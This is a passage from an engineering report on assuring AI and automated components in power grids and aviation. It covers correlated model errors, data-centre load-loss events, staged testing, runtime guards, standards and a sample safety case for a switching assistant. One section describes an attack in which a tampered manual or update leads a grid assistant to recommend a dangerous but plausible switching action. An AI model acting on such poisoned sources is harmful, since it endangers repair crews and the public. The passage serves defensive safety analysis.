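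Suppose a grid operator gives two models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions about equipment, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Each model gets 100 wrong, and staff review only the questions on which the models disagree. If the errors are independent and the wrong choices random, both models fail on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on about three, so staff miss about three of the first model's 100 errors. But if both models fail on the same 50 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, staff miss 30. Comparing the models still reveals most of the first model's errors, but staff miss about nine times as many as they would in the first case.

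The 50 questions in this example are invented, and exam questions and job applications are very different from control room work. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on many tests. Still, an operator can't assume that two products will fail independently just because they have different names. AI weather models from different developers, for instance, also tend to make errors on the same record-breaking events.

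A less accurate backup can therefore be the better choice if it rarely fails at the same time as the main model. Suppose an AI model that forecasts demand makes a dangerous error on ten days in 1,000. A second AI model, trained on the same data, also makes ten dangerous errors, six of them on the same days as the first. A simple formula based on last week's demand and today's temperature makes 30 dangerous errors, but only one falls on a day when the main model fails. With the second AI model as the backup, six days would have no usable forecast, compared with one day if the formula were used.

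### What diversity costs

The panel asked NATS why its backup didn't run different software. NATS replied that the main obstacle was the cost of developing a second program, integrating it and proving it safe. It does use diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic organisation that used diverse software for flight plans. They also said the backup's main purpose was to cover hardware failures and broken connections.

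This makes sense because a radar failure could leave controllers unable to keep aircraft apart, while after a flight planning failure they still have hours of stored data and time to reduce traffic. If money for diversity is limited, radar and radio should come first. There were no safety incidents in August 2023, which supports that priority.

The case is weaker once we count the costs to other people. A failure costing £75 million to £100 million every five years averages £15 million to £20 million a year. A second program that prevented every such failure would be worth at most that much a year, and one that prevented half of them would be worth at most £7.5 million to £10 million. The review gives no price for the program, and a single failure is weak evidence of how often others will happen. Airlines alone bore about £65 million of the cost, so the company that decides whether to buy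 diverse software would receive only part of the benefit.

Separately written programs are also less independent than they seem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. Programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification. Conventional programs can therefore share errors, as language models do, which is another reason to measure how much their failures overlap.

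Using two different AI models also creates ongoing work. The operator has to test both after each update, and someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. Letting either model raise an alarm increases false alarms. If each model falsely flags one percent of healthy machines, together they will flag nearly two percent, unless their false alarms overlap.

NATS could have kept the offending flight plan away from the backup, which would have been cheaper than a second program. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. The panel went further and concluded that the system should have had a better way to contain such plans, such as quarantining them.

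NATS and the manufacturer gave several reasons for the original design. The error interrupted the program before it could finish the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The program also couldn't distinguish one faulty plan from many, and losing a message could corrupt later changes to the same flight. NATS therefore considered it safest for the program to stop.

In June 2024, NATS undermined part of that defence when its tests showed that quarantining the plan was technically possible. The original 2018 version of FPRSA-R would have sent the same plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the rest. It contained a check for nonsensical results that NATS hadn't known about, and the manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021.

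If the program set aside faulty plans without limit, controllers could lose track of a growing number of flights. A simple rule could allow it to set aside three plans in an hour, alert staff to each one and stop at the fourth. The same rule would suit an AI component whose output fails a check. The input that caused the failure would go to a person or a simpler method, and never straight to an identical copy of the component.

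### Feedback between automated systems

Automated systems can also fail together without sharing a weakness, by reacting to the effects of one another's actions. This happened on a small scale, between only two programs, when the queue kept resending the same flight plan. It can happen on a much larger scale when thousands of controllers respond to one electricity price.

In a hypothetical region, the price of electricity changes every 15 minutes and rises by €1 per megawatt-hour for every extra 10 megawatts of demand. Each household battery and car charger responds by using 0.1 kilowatts less in the next period for every €1 the price rises, and 0.1 kilowatts more for every €1 it falls.

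With 50,000 units, a €1 price rise cuts demand by 5 megawatts. If the units' combined demand happens to be 100 megawatts above its usual level, the price rises by €10, and they use 50 megawatts less than usual in the next period. The price then falls to €5 below its usual level, so they use 25 megawatts more than usual, and the swings soon disappear. With 150,000 units, the same €10 rise makes them use 150 megawatts less than usual, which is a larger swing than the original 100 megawatts, and each later swing is larger again.

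| Period | 50,000 units | 150,000 units | 150,000 units, a third adjusting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 MW above usual | 100 MW above | 100 MW above |
| 1 | 50 MW below | 150 MW below | 17 MW above |
| 2 | 25 MW above | 225 MW above | 3 MW above |
| 3 | 13 MW below | 338 MW below | Less than 1 MW above |

Each swing is *n*/100,000 times the size of the one before, where *n* is the number of units. Above 100,000 units, the swings grow until every unit is fully on or fully off. No unit is faulty, and each follows the same sensible rule in all three cases.

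The last column shows one remedy, in which a randomly chosen third of the units adjust in each period and the rest carry on as before. Making units respond more gently, or to an average of several recent prices, would also help. All three remedies improve stability but slow the response a little.

This kind of feedback does not require AI, since the example uses a fixed rule. Learned controllers could make the feedback harder to predict. Units trained on the same price history may all learn to wait for the same low-priced 15 minutes, and their response may be stronger than the developers expected. Thapa and colleagues point out that synchronised automation and common models can let failures cascade along routes that a map of physical connections does not show. For example, two batteries 500 kilometres apart may switch on at the same moment even if they share no local power line.

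A test of one unit would not find the problem, because one battery can't move the price. Even a trial with 10,000 units would look stable, since each swing would be a tenth the size of the one before. The supplier has to simulate as many units as it and its competitors expect to have installed, with the price responding to their demand. Replaying last year's prices would also miss the problem, because those prices don't respond to the controllers.

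### Data centres that leave the grid together

The data centres that run AI have become large enough to disturb the grid that supplies them. The best-documented events began with ordinary faults on power lines, and conventional protection equipment at the data centres then made the disturbances worse. There is no evidence that an AI model decided to disconnect anything, so these events illustrate the effects of AI's electricity use, although the sites also ran work unrelated to AI.

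When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit on a power line, the voltage nearby falls until switches isolate the line, usually within a fraction of a second. Computers are sensitive to such dips, so a data centre may switch to batteries and then to its own generators. This is a reasonable way for one site to protect its servers, but if sixty 60-megawatt sites do it at once, the grid loses 3,600 megawatts of demand with no warning.

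On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off the grid simultaneously in the eastern US. According to POWER Magazine, it began when a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, published the official account, *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. It tells planners and operators to expect that large amounts of data centre demand may drop off even when the grid's own equipment clears a fault normally.

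Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* reports that the data centres were disconnected by their own protection and control systems, not by the utility's switches. The voltage rose to 1.07 times its normal level, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage. According to NERC's explanation in NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, the event was unexpected because planners had traditionally prepared the grid for the sudden loss of large power stations, not for the loss of this much demand at once.

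Protection systems at some of the sites may have counted the dips and disconnected after a set number. In *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation for NERC, Bauer (2025) highlighted a "3 strikes you're out" approach to protection in data centres. Grid equipment often reconnects a faulty line automatically in case the fault was temporary. If the fault is permanent, each attempt causes another dip. A single broken part can therefore disconnect a site that is set to tolerate only two dips, along with all its neighbours that have the same setting.

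A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed on 17 February 2025. The largest so far came at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. PJM, which operates the grid there, reports that the first data centres to disconnect were using 2,970 megawatts. With less power flowing, the voltage on the network rose, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect as well.

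The first wave was a common-mode failure, because many sites responded in the same way to the same dip. The second was a cascade, because it happened in response to the first group disconnecting. For every 100 megawatts in the first wave, another 37 followed. If that number had stayed above 100, each wave would have been larger than the last until no sensitive sites were left. The ratio depends on how the remaining sites have set their equipment, so the ratio from this event can't be used to predict the ratio in the next one.

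The published figures differ slightly. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM gives the total as about 3,800 and recorded a fall in demand across its region from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of 3,779. Other customers' demand was changing at the same time, and the first measurements of each wave may have been imprecise. By any of these figures, the event was more than twice the size of each earlier one.

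PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed. It reports large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effects on reliability. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, gives the likely cause as the data centres' "ride-through" performance, meaning their ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The committee's chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the fault had cleared normally and the data centres were disconnecting too early.

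Grid operators have faced a similar problem before. Many wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of the settings on their inverters, the devices that convert their output for the grid. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants to ride through such disturbances without disconnecting. Losing data centres causes the opposite problem because it leaves the grid with too much power.

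A grid and its demand forecast depend on each other when the forecast runs in a data centre that the grid powers. During a disturbance, the forecast is only as reliable as the data centre's batteries and generators. An assessor should ask the data centre operator when the site disconnects from the grid and how it reconnects, because many sites reconnecting at once would be another sudden shock to the grid.

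### What has changed since

NERC first asked for voluntary action, in an alert issued in September 2025. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for what NERC calls computational loads, such as AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. NERC (2026) acknowledged that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), some of these changes in demand happen within seconds, which leaves little or no time to respond. People would therefore be too slow to approve each response, as they are when a power station is suddenly lost.

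NERC issued a stronger alert on 4 May 2026. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They should collect each site's protection settings, including the voltage at which it reconnects, and simulate the loss of many sites at once. Before a site enters service, they should test it, if possible, with its computers running and the voltage 10 percent above and below normal. They should install recorders that show how each site behaves in a disturbance, and review the site again if it changes use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

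The actions are not mandatory, despite the name. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for not taking the actions. The July event happened 12 days before that deadline.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

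The size threshold matters because the danger comes from many sites acting together. NERC's draft rules for registering sites, as they stood in May, started at 20 megawatts. A 50-megawatt threshold would exempt forty neighbouring sites of 45 megawatts each, which together use 1,800 megawatts, more than the grid lost in July 2024. A threshold based on the total demand that could respond to one fault would fit the risk better, though it would be harder to administer.

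The first NERC standards also omit minimum ride-through requirements, the ones most relevant to the July event. PJM's Wharton said in August that these would probably have to wait until 2027. PJM is trying to act sooner in its own region. In September, it outlined draft limits on the voltage and frequency disturbances that a large site must tolerate without disconnecting, and rules on how the site's demand should recover after a fault (PJM, 2026). On 16 November, it sent FERC a proposal intended to keep data centres connected through such disturbances (PJM, 2026).

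To stay connected through a deeper dip, data centres may have to buy different power equipment to protect their servers. NERC recognises this in its alert and asks grid companies to improve ride-through only as far as the equipment allows. A site still being designed can choose equipment with wider limits, whereas an existing one may have to replace its equipment. PJM's David Souder similarly said that the requirements need to be in place before a site connects.

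## Test the system and argue that it is safe

An AI component needs testing before anyone relies on it, but nobody can list all the inputs it will receive, and its most dangerous failures may be years apart. Testing can therefore support only limited claims about safety, and the operator needs other evidence for broader ones.

When a power line carries too much current, an AI assistant in a grid control room might recommend which switches to open or close so that some of the power takes another route. An operator would then decide whether to follow the recommendation.

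### Five stages of testing

Testing should start with cheap trials that can't hurt anyone and move gradually towards real use. Before each stage begins, the operator should write down which results would stop progress, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop progress |
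|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Performance in situations that have already happened | Effects of the AI's own actions | Worse than the present method on the hardest past days |
| Simulation with rare and faulty inputs | Response to events too rare or dangerous to wait for | Anything the simulator leaves out | A dangerous action that no other safeguard blocks |
| Running beside the live system without control | Performance on live data, with its gaps and delays | What the AI's actions would have caused | A dangerous recommendation, or repeated late ones |
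| Limited use | Real effects, and how staff use the AI | Rare failures, or behaviour in other regions | An action outside the limits, or a fallback that fails |
| Wider use | Performance in more varied conditions | Safety after the next change | An error rate above the agreed maximum |

In the first stage, engineers might replay last summer's line overloads and compare the assistant's recommendations with the best solutions they can find. The cases must come from a period that the developers didn't use for training. Old records also show only what happened after the operators' choices, so if the assistant would have opened a different switch, engineers can't tell from the record what that would have done.

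A simulator can fill that gap by creating situations that have never occurred. The UK flight plan failure needed four conditions at once, according to the Civil Aviation Authority, and the same flight had operated on other days without meeting them all. It took almost five years of real traffic to produce that combination. Suppose engineers list 20 oddities that could affect the assistant, such as a frozen sensor, a duplicated name or a missing switch position. There are 4,845 ways to combine four of them, and a computer could test them all in under four days at one minute each. The test would cover only the oddities on the list, but some are easy to think of. For example, aviation engineers already knew that waypoints can share names, and more than 3,000 do.

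In the third stage, often called shadow running, the assistant receives live data and records its recommendations, but operators don't see them. This suits infrastructure because the service carries on as usual. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, point out that AI security researchers usually assume they can repeat experiments offline, while infrastructure operators run continuous services and have only short windows for testing. Engineers should judge each recommendation before they learn what the operator did, or they may treat agreement as proof that both were right.

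Shadow running should also use the computers that will run the finished system. Developers often train a model on powerful machines and then move it to smaller ones, which can subtly change its output, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's comparison of European and US aviation rules, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Limited use might mean running the system in one region, in mild weather, with an experienced operator approving each action. This is the first stage that shows whether staff accept recommendations too readily or ignore them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly wants to start with advisory functions whose failure would do little harm, and regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience.

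Before the assistant is used in a new region, it should go through simulation and shadow running there, because the new network has different lines and weak points. If its error rate then rises above the agreed maximum, it should return to the previous stage while engineers find out why.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

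(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A system with no failures in 1,000 trials could still plausibly fail three times in every 1,000.

The same rule works for time. Five years without a failure support only a rate below about 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. FPRSA-R, the UK flight planning program, had roughly this record when it failed. It had processed 15 million flight plans, which support a rate below one failure in five million plans. At about three million plans a year, this is also 0.6 failures a year, so the number of plans is no stronger evidence than the five years.

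The system's true failure rate may be far below this bound, but the record can't show that. If the system fails once, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The trials also have to be independent. A demand model that runs every hour makes 8,760 forecasts a year, but if the year had three heatwaves, the model has had only about three independent trials in extreme heat. The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for so few trials, but the full formula shows that three heatwaves without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

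Protection systems often need much lower failure rates than this kind of record can demonstrate. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Its general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. The table shows the levels for functions that operate continuously or are needed often, with the clean record that would demonstrate each level.

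| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

Running many copies shortens testing. A thousand identical controllers could collect 300 million hours of operation in 34 years, but they would add little evidence if they all ran under the same conditions.

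When a protective system is needed less than once a year, the standard instead limits the share of demands on which it may fail, from one in ten at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. Demonstrating these rates would take about 30 trials without a failure at level 1 and 30,000 at level 4, which a simulator could run in days if it were realistic enough. A protective device that rarely has to act is therefore much easier to test than a controller that runs continuously.

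Nobody can test software for 34,000 years, so IEC 61508 relies heavily on how engineers develop the software. They write down each requirement, trace it to the code and check that their tests have exercised the code. These methods work poorly for neural networks, which have no line of code for each requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network is safe.

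### When the model or its surroundings change

The 3/*n* rule applies only to trials of the current system under similar conditions. This weakens FPRSA-R's record further, because the manufacturer rewrote much of the program in 2021. Even if the new version entered service on 1 January 2021, it had run for less than two years and eight months when it failed. That record alone supports only an upper bound of about 1.1 failures a year. The flight plans processed by the old version were poor evidence about the new one, which lacked the original's check for nonsensical results.

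A learned model can change much more often. If a vendor retrains the assistant every month, no version runs for more than about 30 days. Thirty days without a failure support only the claim that a version fails less than once every ten days, even if the product has worked perfectly for years.

An operator usually doesn't need to discard all the earlier evidence after an update. If the update changes only the colours on the screen, almost everything learned about the recommendations still applies. After retraining, the operator should rerun the recorded and simulated cases, examine every recommendation that has changed, and repeat some of the shadow running. A new computer can matter as much as a new model. The European approach that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to check again after any change to the computing platform, and earlier certification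 doesn't carry over automatically.

Evidence can also become outdated when the model stays the same. Suppose engineers tested the assistant on a network with demand of up to 9,000 megawatts, and a large data centre then raises the peak to 9,400. The tests no longer cover the busiest hours. The operator should keep a written record of the tested conditions so that staff can tell when the network goes outside them.

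### A simple guard around the AI

An operator can instead accept that the AI will sometimes be wrong and rely on a simple guard, like the conventional controller that limits the chlorine dose at the waterworks. The guard checks each action the AI proposes against fixed rules, and if the action breaks one, the guard blocks it or substitutes a safe one. Engineers can verify the guard thoroughly because it is small and its rules are explicit.

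*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a guard of this kind on a simulated grid. The AI was a neural network that had learned by trial and error, and at each step it could disconnect a line or do nothing. The guard simulated the result one step ahead, and if any line would carry more than 98 percent of its limit, it vetoed the action and left the grid as it was.

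In the hardest test, Malik forced a line out of service and measured how many of 200 steps the grid survived. One version had a redesigned controller in which the AI chose among broader goals for the network's layout. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| AI with guard | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
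| Redesigned AI with guard | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The guard helped the original AI survive three times as long, but the most heavily loaded line still reached 114 percent of its limit, probably because a veto only prevents the AI from making things worse. If the loss of one line has already overloaded another, doing nothing leaves the overload in place. A guard therefore needs a fallback action that is safe in an emergency as well as on a normal day.

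The redesigned controller did much better, but its guard intervened only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the redesign. A result for the redesigned controller without a guard would have settled the question, but Malik gives none for this test. The 20 runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

The guard also made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the grid, an advantage it would not have in a real control room. Malik acknowledges that real use would need fast and reliable approximations. The preprint is also inconsistent about some details, including the guard's loading limit, so the experiment is better as an illustration than as a measurement of how much a guard helps.

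### Hazards the guard misses, and needless vetoes

Malik's guard checked how heavily the lines were loaded. In a real network, reconnecting a line could keep every load within its limit and still kill a repair crew working on that line. If the guard has no data about repair crews, it will approve the action every time.

Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous action with probability *p*, a share *h* of those actions involve hazards the guard doesn't measure, and the guard misses a share *m* of the others. The chance that a dangerous action gets through is

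*p* × (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *m*).

Let *p* and *m* both be one in 1,000. If the guard measures every hazard, one dangerous action gets through in every million proposals. If it measures only 90 percent of them, one gets through in about every 10,000 proposals. Making the guard's existing checks perfect would barely change that rate, but giving it a list of lines under repair could reduce it.

The Civil Aviation Authority reports that after NATS's 2023 failure, engineers put filters in the message-handling system to keep the same combination of conditions from stopping FPRSA-R again. They could do this without the manufacturer, and they carried out the standard safety checks first. The filters were a sensible immediate repair, but a different kind of unusual flight plan could still pass through them.

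A guard can also intervene when it doesn't need to. On a larger simulated grid, Malik's original AI survived every run without a guard, and its most heavily loaded line reached 88 percent of its limit. Malik's "CBF only" version, which had a guard but not the redesign, also survived every run, but with about 19 vetoes per run and a peak of 91 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the paper describes the AI behind that guard in different ways. The guard looked more useful with the redesigned controller, where it made about 12 vetoes per run and peak loading was 87 percent, compared with 98 percent without it.

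A needless veto can be dangerous if the blocked action was part of a repair. Suppose one line is at 110 percent of its limit, and the assistant has a two-step solution. The first step lowers the peak to 103 percent, and the second lowers it to 85. A guard that rejects anything above 98 percent will block the first step and leave the line at 110. A better guard would compare the action with doing nothing and allow whichever leaves the network safer.

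The operator should test the guard separately by giving it thousands of actions that engineers have already classified as safe or dangerous, and count how often it blocks safe actions or allows dangerous ones. After each veto in shadow running, engineers can simulate what would have happened without it. If most vetoes prevent no harm, staff will probably look for a way to switch the guard off.

Thapa and colleagues want guards to be part of a wider "runtime assurance envelope". The envelope would specify what an AI may observe, recommend or change, how uncertain it should be before it calls a person, and which fallback remains safe when equipment is damaged. They list it as an open research problem, so operators can't yet buy a proven one.

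### What standards accept in 2026

Standards bodies are still working out when a learned model can be part of a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discusses AI only for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, for using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and for using AI to design safety functions. But it is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

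A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn these topics into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, says engineers should use its first part together with existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Carmakers already have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a publicly available specification, which is a step below a full international standard.

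Aviation regulators have gone further in specifying which learned components they will consider. Engineers grade aviation software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level D, where the effects would be minor. A further level covers software that doesn't affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude learned components from levels A and B. The first release of ED-324, a joint industry standard, has the same limit because the working group could not agree on guidance for those levels.

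ED-324 is also late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, the European body helping to write it, still listed it as under development in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The working group's page gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The group doesn't expect to finish its study of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method Malik used, until mid-2027.

EASA published its proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover models trained on labelled or unlabelled data, and Unmanned Airspace reports that reinforcement learning and generative AI will be covered later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that discusses reinforcement learning and systems that work with no person present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving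 towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

The proposed rules don't let a certified system keep learning while it operates. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says developers must train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This lets evidence about one version accumulate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It tells Halldale that AI should have no operational authority in safety-critical work, even in a limited role.

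In the US, the FAA works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agency's agreement with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on how to show that a small neural network meets the existing rules. The network suggests a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to use it. Collins chose this level D function partly because its failure would do little harm.

| Document or regulator | Status in 2026 | What it accepts or covers |
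|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Published | AI for fault correction "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Describes AI in safety functions and guards around AI, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Will set requirements for both |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| ED-324, for aviation | Draft, due 31 December | Learned components at levels C and D |
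| EASA | Rules proposed | Excludes levels A and B at first, and learning during operation |
| FAA | Case by case | Agreed a method for one level D neural network |

The two regulators also differ about evidence. The FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. The agency wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for. An assessor needs both these measurements and evidence of a good development process. The measurements would expose a well-documented model that performs badly, but they can't demonstrate very low failure rates, because by the 3/*n* rule that would take too many tests. A good process makes some hidden errors less likely, but it doesn't show how many remain.

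None of the AI documents in the table is specific to electricity, so a grid operator has to adapt them. The closest aviation equivalent to the switching assistant is probably the altitude adviser, although a bad switching decision could do far more harm than an inefficient altitude.

### A safety case for the switching assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EASA (2026), in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, suggests asking applicants to describe the system's purpose, limits, human role, data, test evidence and monitoring before any discussion of how to approve it. It also suggests asking what the system should not be used for.

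For the invented assistant, the main claim might be that version 1.4, used only to recommend switching in the northern region, will cause no more dangerous switching errors than operators make without it. In this example, operators working alone make one such error every ten years. The operator supports the main claim with narrower ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous | 3,000 recommendations in shadow running, none dangerous | The five months included no major storm |
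| The guard blocks actions that would overload a line | It blocked all 30,000 such actions in a simulator | The simulator may have the wrong limits for some lines |
| The guard measures nine out of ten types of dangerous action | Engineers' review of past switching errors | The AI may make kinds of errors that people don't |
| Operators reject most of the dangerous recommendations that remain | They rejected 51 of 60 planted in training exercises | They knew that they were in an exercise |
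| The assistant reads only genuine manuals and current data | Signed documents and automatic checks on their age | A genuine manual can contain a mistake |

A rough calculation combines these claims. At 20 recommendations a day, the assistant makes 7,300 a year, of which up to 7.3 could be dangerous. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly over the ten types, the guard stops nearly all of them except the one in ten it doesn't measure, or 0.73 a year. Operators then reject 85 percent of those, which leaves about 0.11 a year, or one every nine years. This rate is slightly worse than that of operators working alone, so the evidence doesn't yet support the main claim.

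Operator review may be weaker than it seems, because the dangerous recommendations that pass the guard may also be the ones that look most convincing to a person. If operators reject only half of them, a dangerous action will happen about every three years. EASA makes the more general point that simply placing a person in the loop is not enough.

The operator can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money. If the guard had access to the repair crews' work permits, the share of unmeasured hazards would fall from 10 percent to 2. The estimate would then improve to one dangerous action every 46 years, or every 14 years if operators catch only half. Both figures are better than the operators' own record. Getting the same improvement from shadow running alone would require 15,000 clean recommendations from the assistant, which would take about two years.

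The figures are still only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If the doubt about storms remains, the operator can limit the claim to ordinary weather and switch the assistant off when forecasters expect a storm. The narrower claim may be less useful to the company, but the evidence would support it.

### Checking the case for gaps

Thapa and colleagues describe an attack that this calculation doesn't account for. An attacker tampers with a manual, software update or other source that a grid assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends a dangerous but plausible switching action, and an operator under pressure accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The calculation treats dangerous recommendations as occasional accidents, but an attacker could cause the same one every time and choose a hazard that the guard doesn't measure.

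Their review proposes five criteria, derived from published research, for judging whether a security measure will be useful in infrastructure. They say the criteria aren't a complete compliance framework. The criteria barely cover ordinary accuracy, so a system could do well on all five and still give bad advice in a heatwave. But the criteria do expose several gaps in the sketched safety case.

The first criterion is how long unsafe behaviour lasts before someone contains it, a figure the safety case does not include. Suppose staff take 20 minutes to notice a pattern of bad recommendations, 15 to confirm it and five to switch the assistant off. At 20 recommendations a day, the assistant would probably make no more than one in those 40 minutes. During a storm, it might make 20 an hour, or about 13 before anyone stopped it. The operator should time this response in an exercise, including the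 check that the assistant has stopped.

Thapa and colleagues assess explainability by whether an explanation helps an operator decide, under time pressure, whether to trust, override or abandon a recommendation. Operators rejected 85 percent of the bad recommendations in the training exercises, which is some evidence that the explanations help. The safety case should record what operators could see on the screen during those exercises, because the 85 percent figure may no longer apply if a later version hides the sources of the assistant's information. A useful display would show the assistant's uncertainty, the age and source of its information, any limit the recommended action would break, and the alternatives.

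The safety case is weakest on adversarial robustness, meaning safety against someone trying to make the system fail. It needs tests in which one team combines several attacks, such as altering a manual while delaying sensor data, because testing each attack separately could miss the effects of combining them.

Signed documents partly address the fourth criterion, supply-chain risk. A signature can show that a manual came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since. But, as Thapa and colleagues point out, knowing where a component came from doesn't prove that it behaves safely. The case also needs evidence that staff can quickly remove a suspect model or document and go back to an earlier one.

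The case does not cover incident response. After a dangerous recommendation, investigators would need the model version, the live data, the instructions the assistant received and the exact manual pages it used. If the assistant saves only its final recommendation, they may never learn whether it misread a correct page or followed a false one.

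## Control updates, tampering and the loss of suppliers

A safety case covers particular versions of a model, its data and the software around it. Suppliers can change any of these from another country, often without asking the operator. The change may be a mistake or an attack, and sometimes the supplier stops providing the service.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows and starts early when the machine boots, so a crash there brings down the whole computer. CrowdStrike tests each new version at length. Between versions, it sends out small data files that describe new attack techniques, so that customers don't have to wait for the next release.

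CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in a feature added in February 2024 to detect one family of attack techniques. The feature's definition listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because the tests and the first few data files all had a wildcard in position 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

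On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value in position 21. A checking program approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values. On customers' computers, the 21st value did not exist, so Falcon read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the affected computers went into reboot loops. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banking and healthcare among the affected services. Ten days after the outage, about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. Falcon contains trained models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as separate from them, so AI played no part in the failure.

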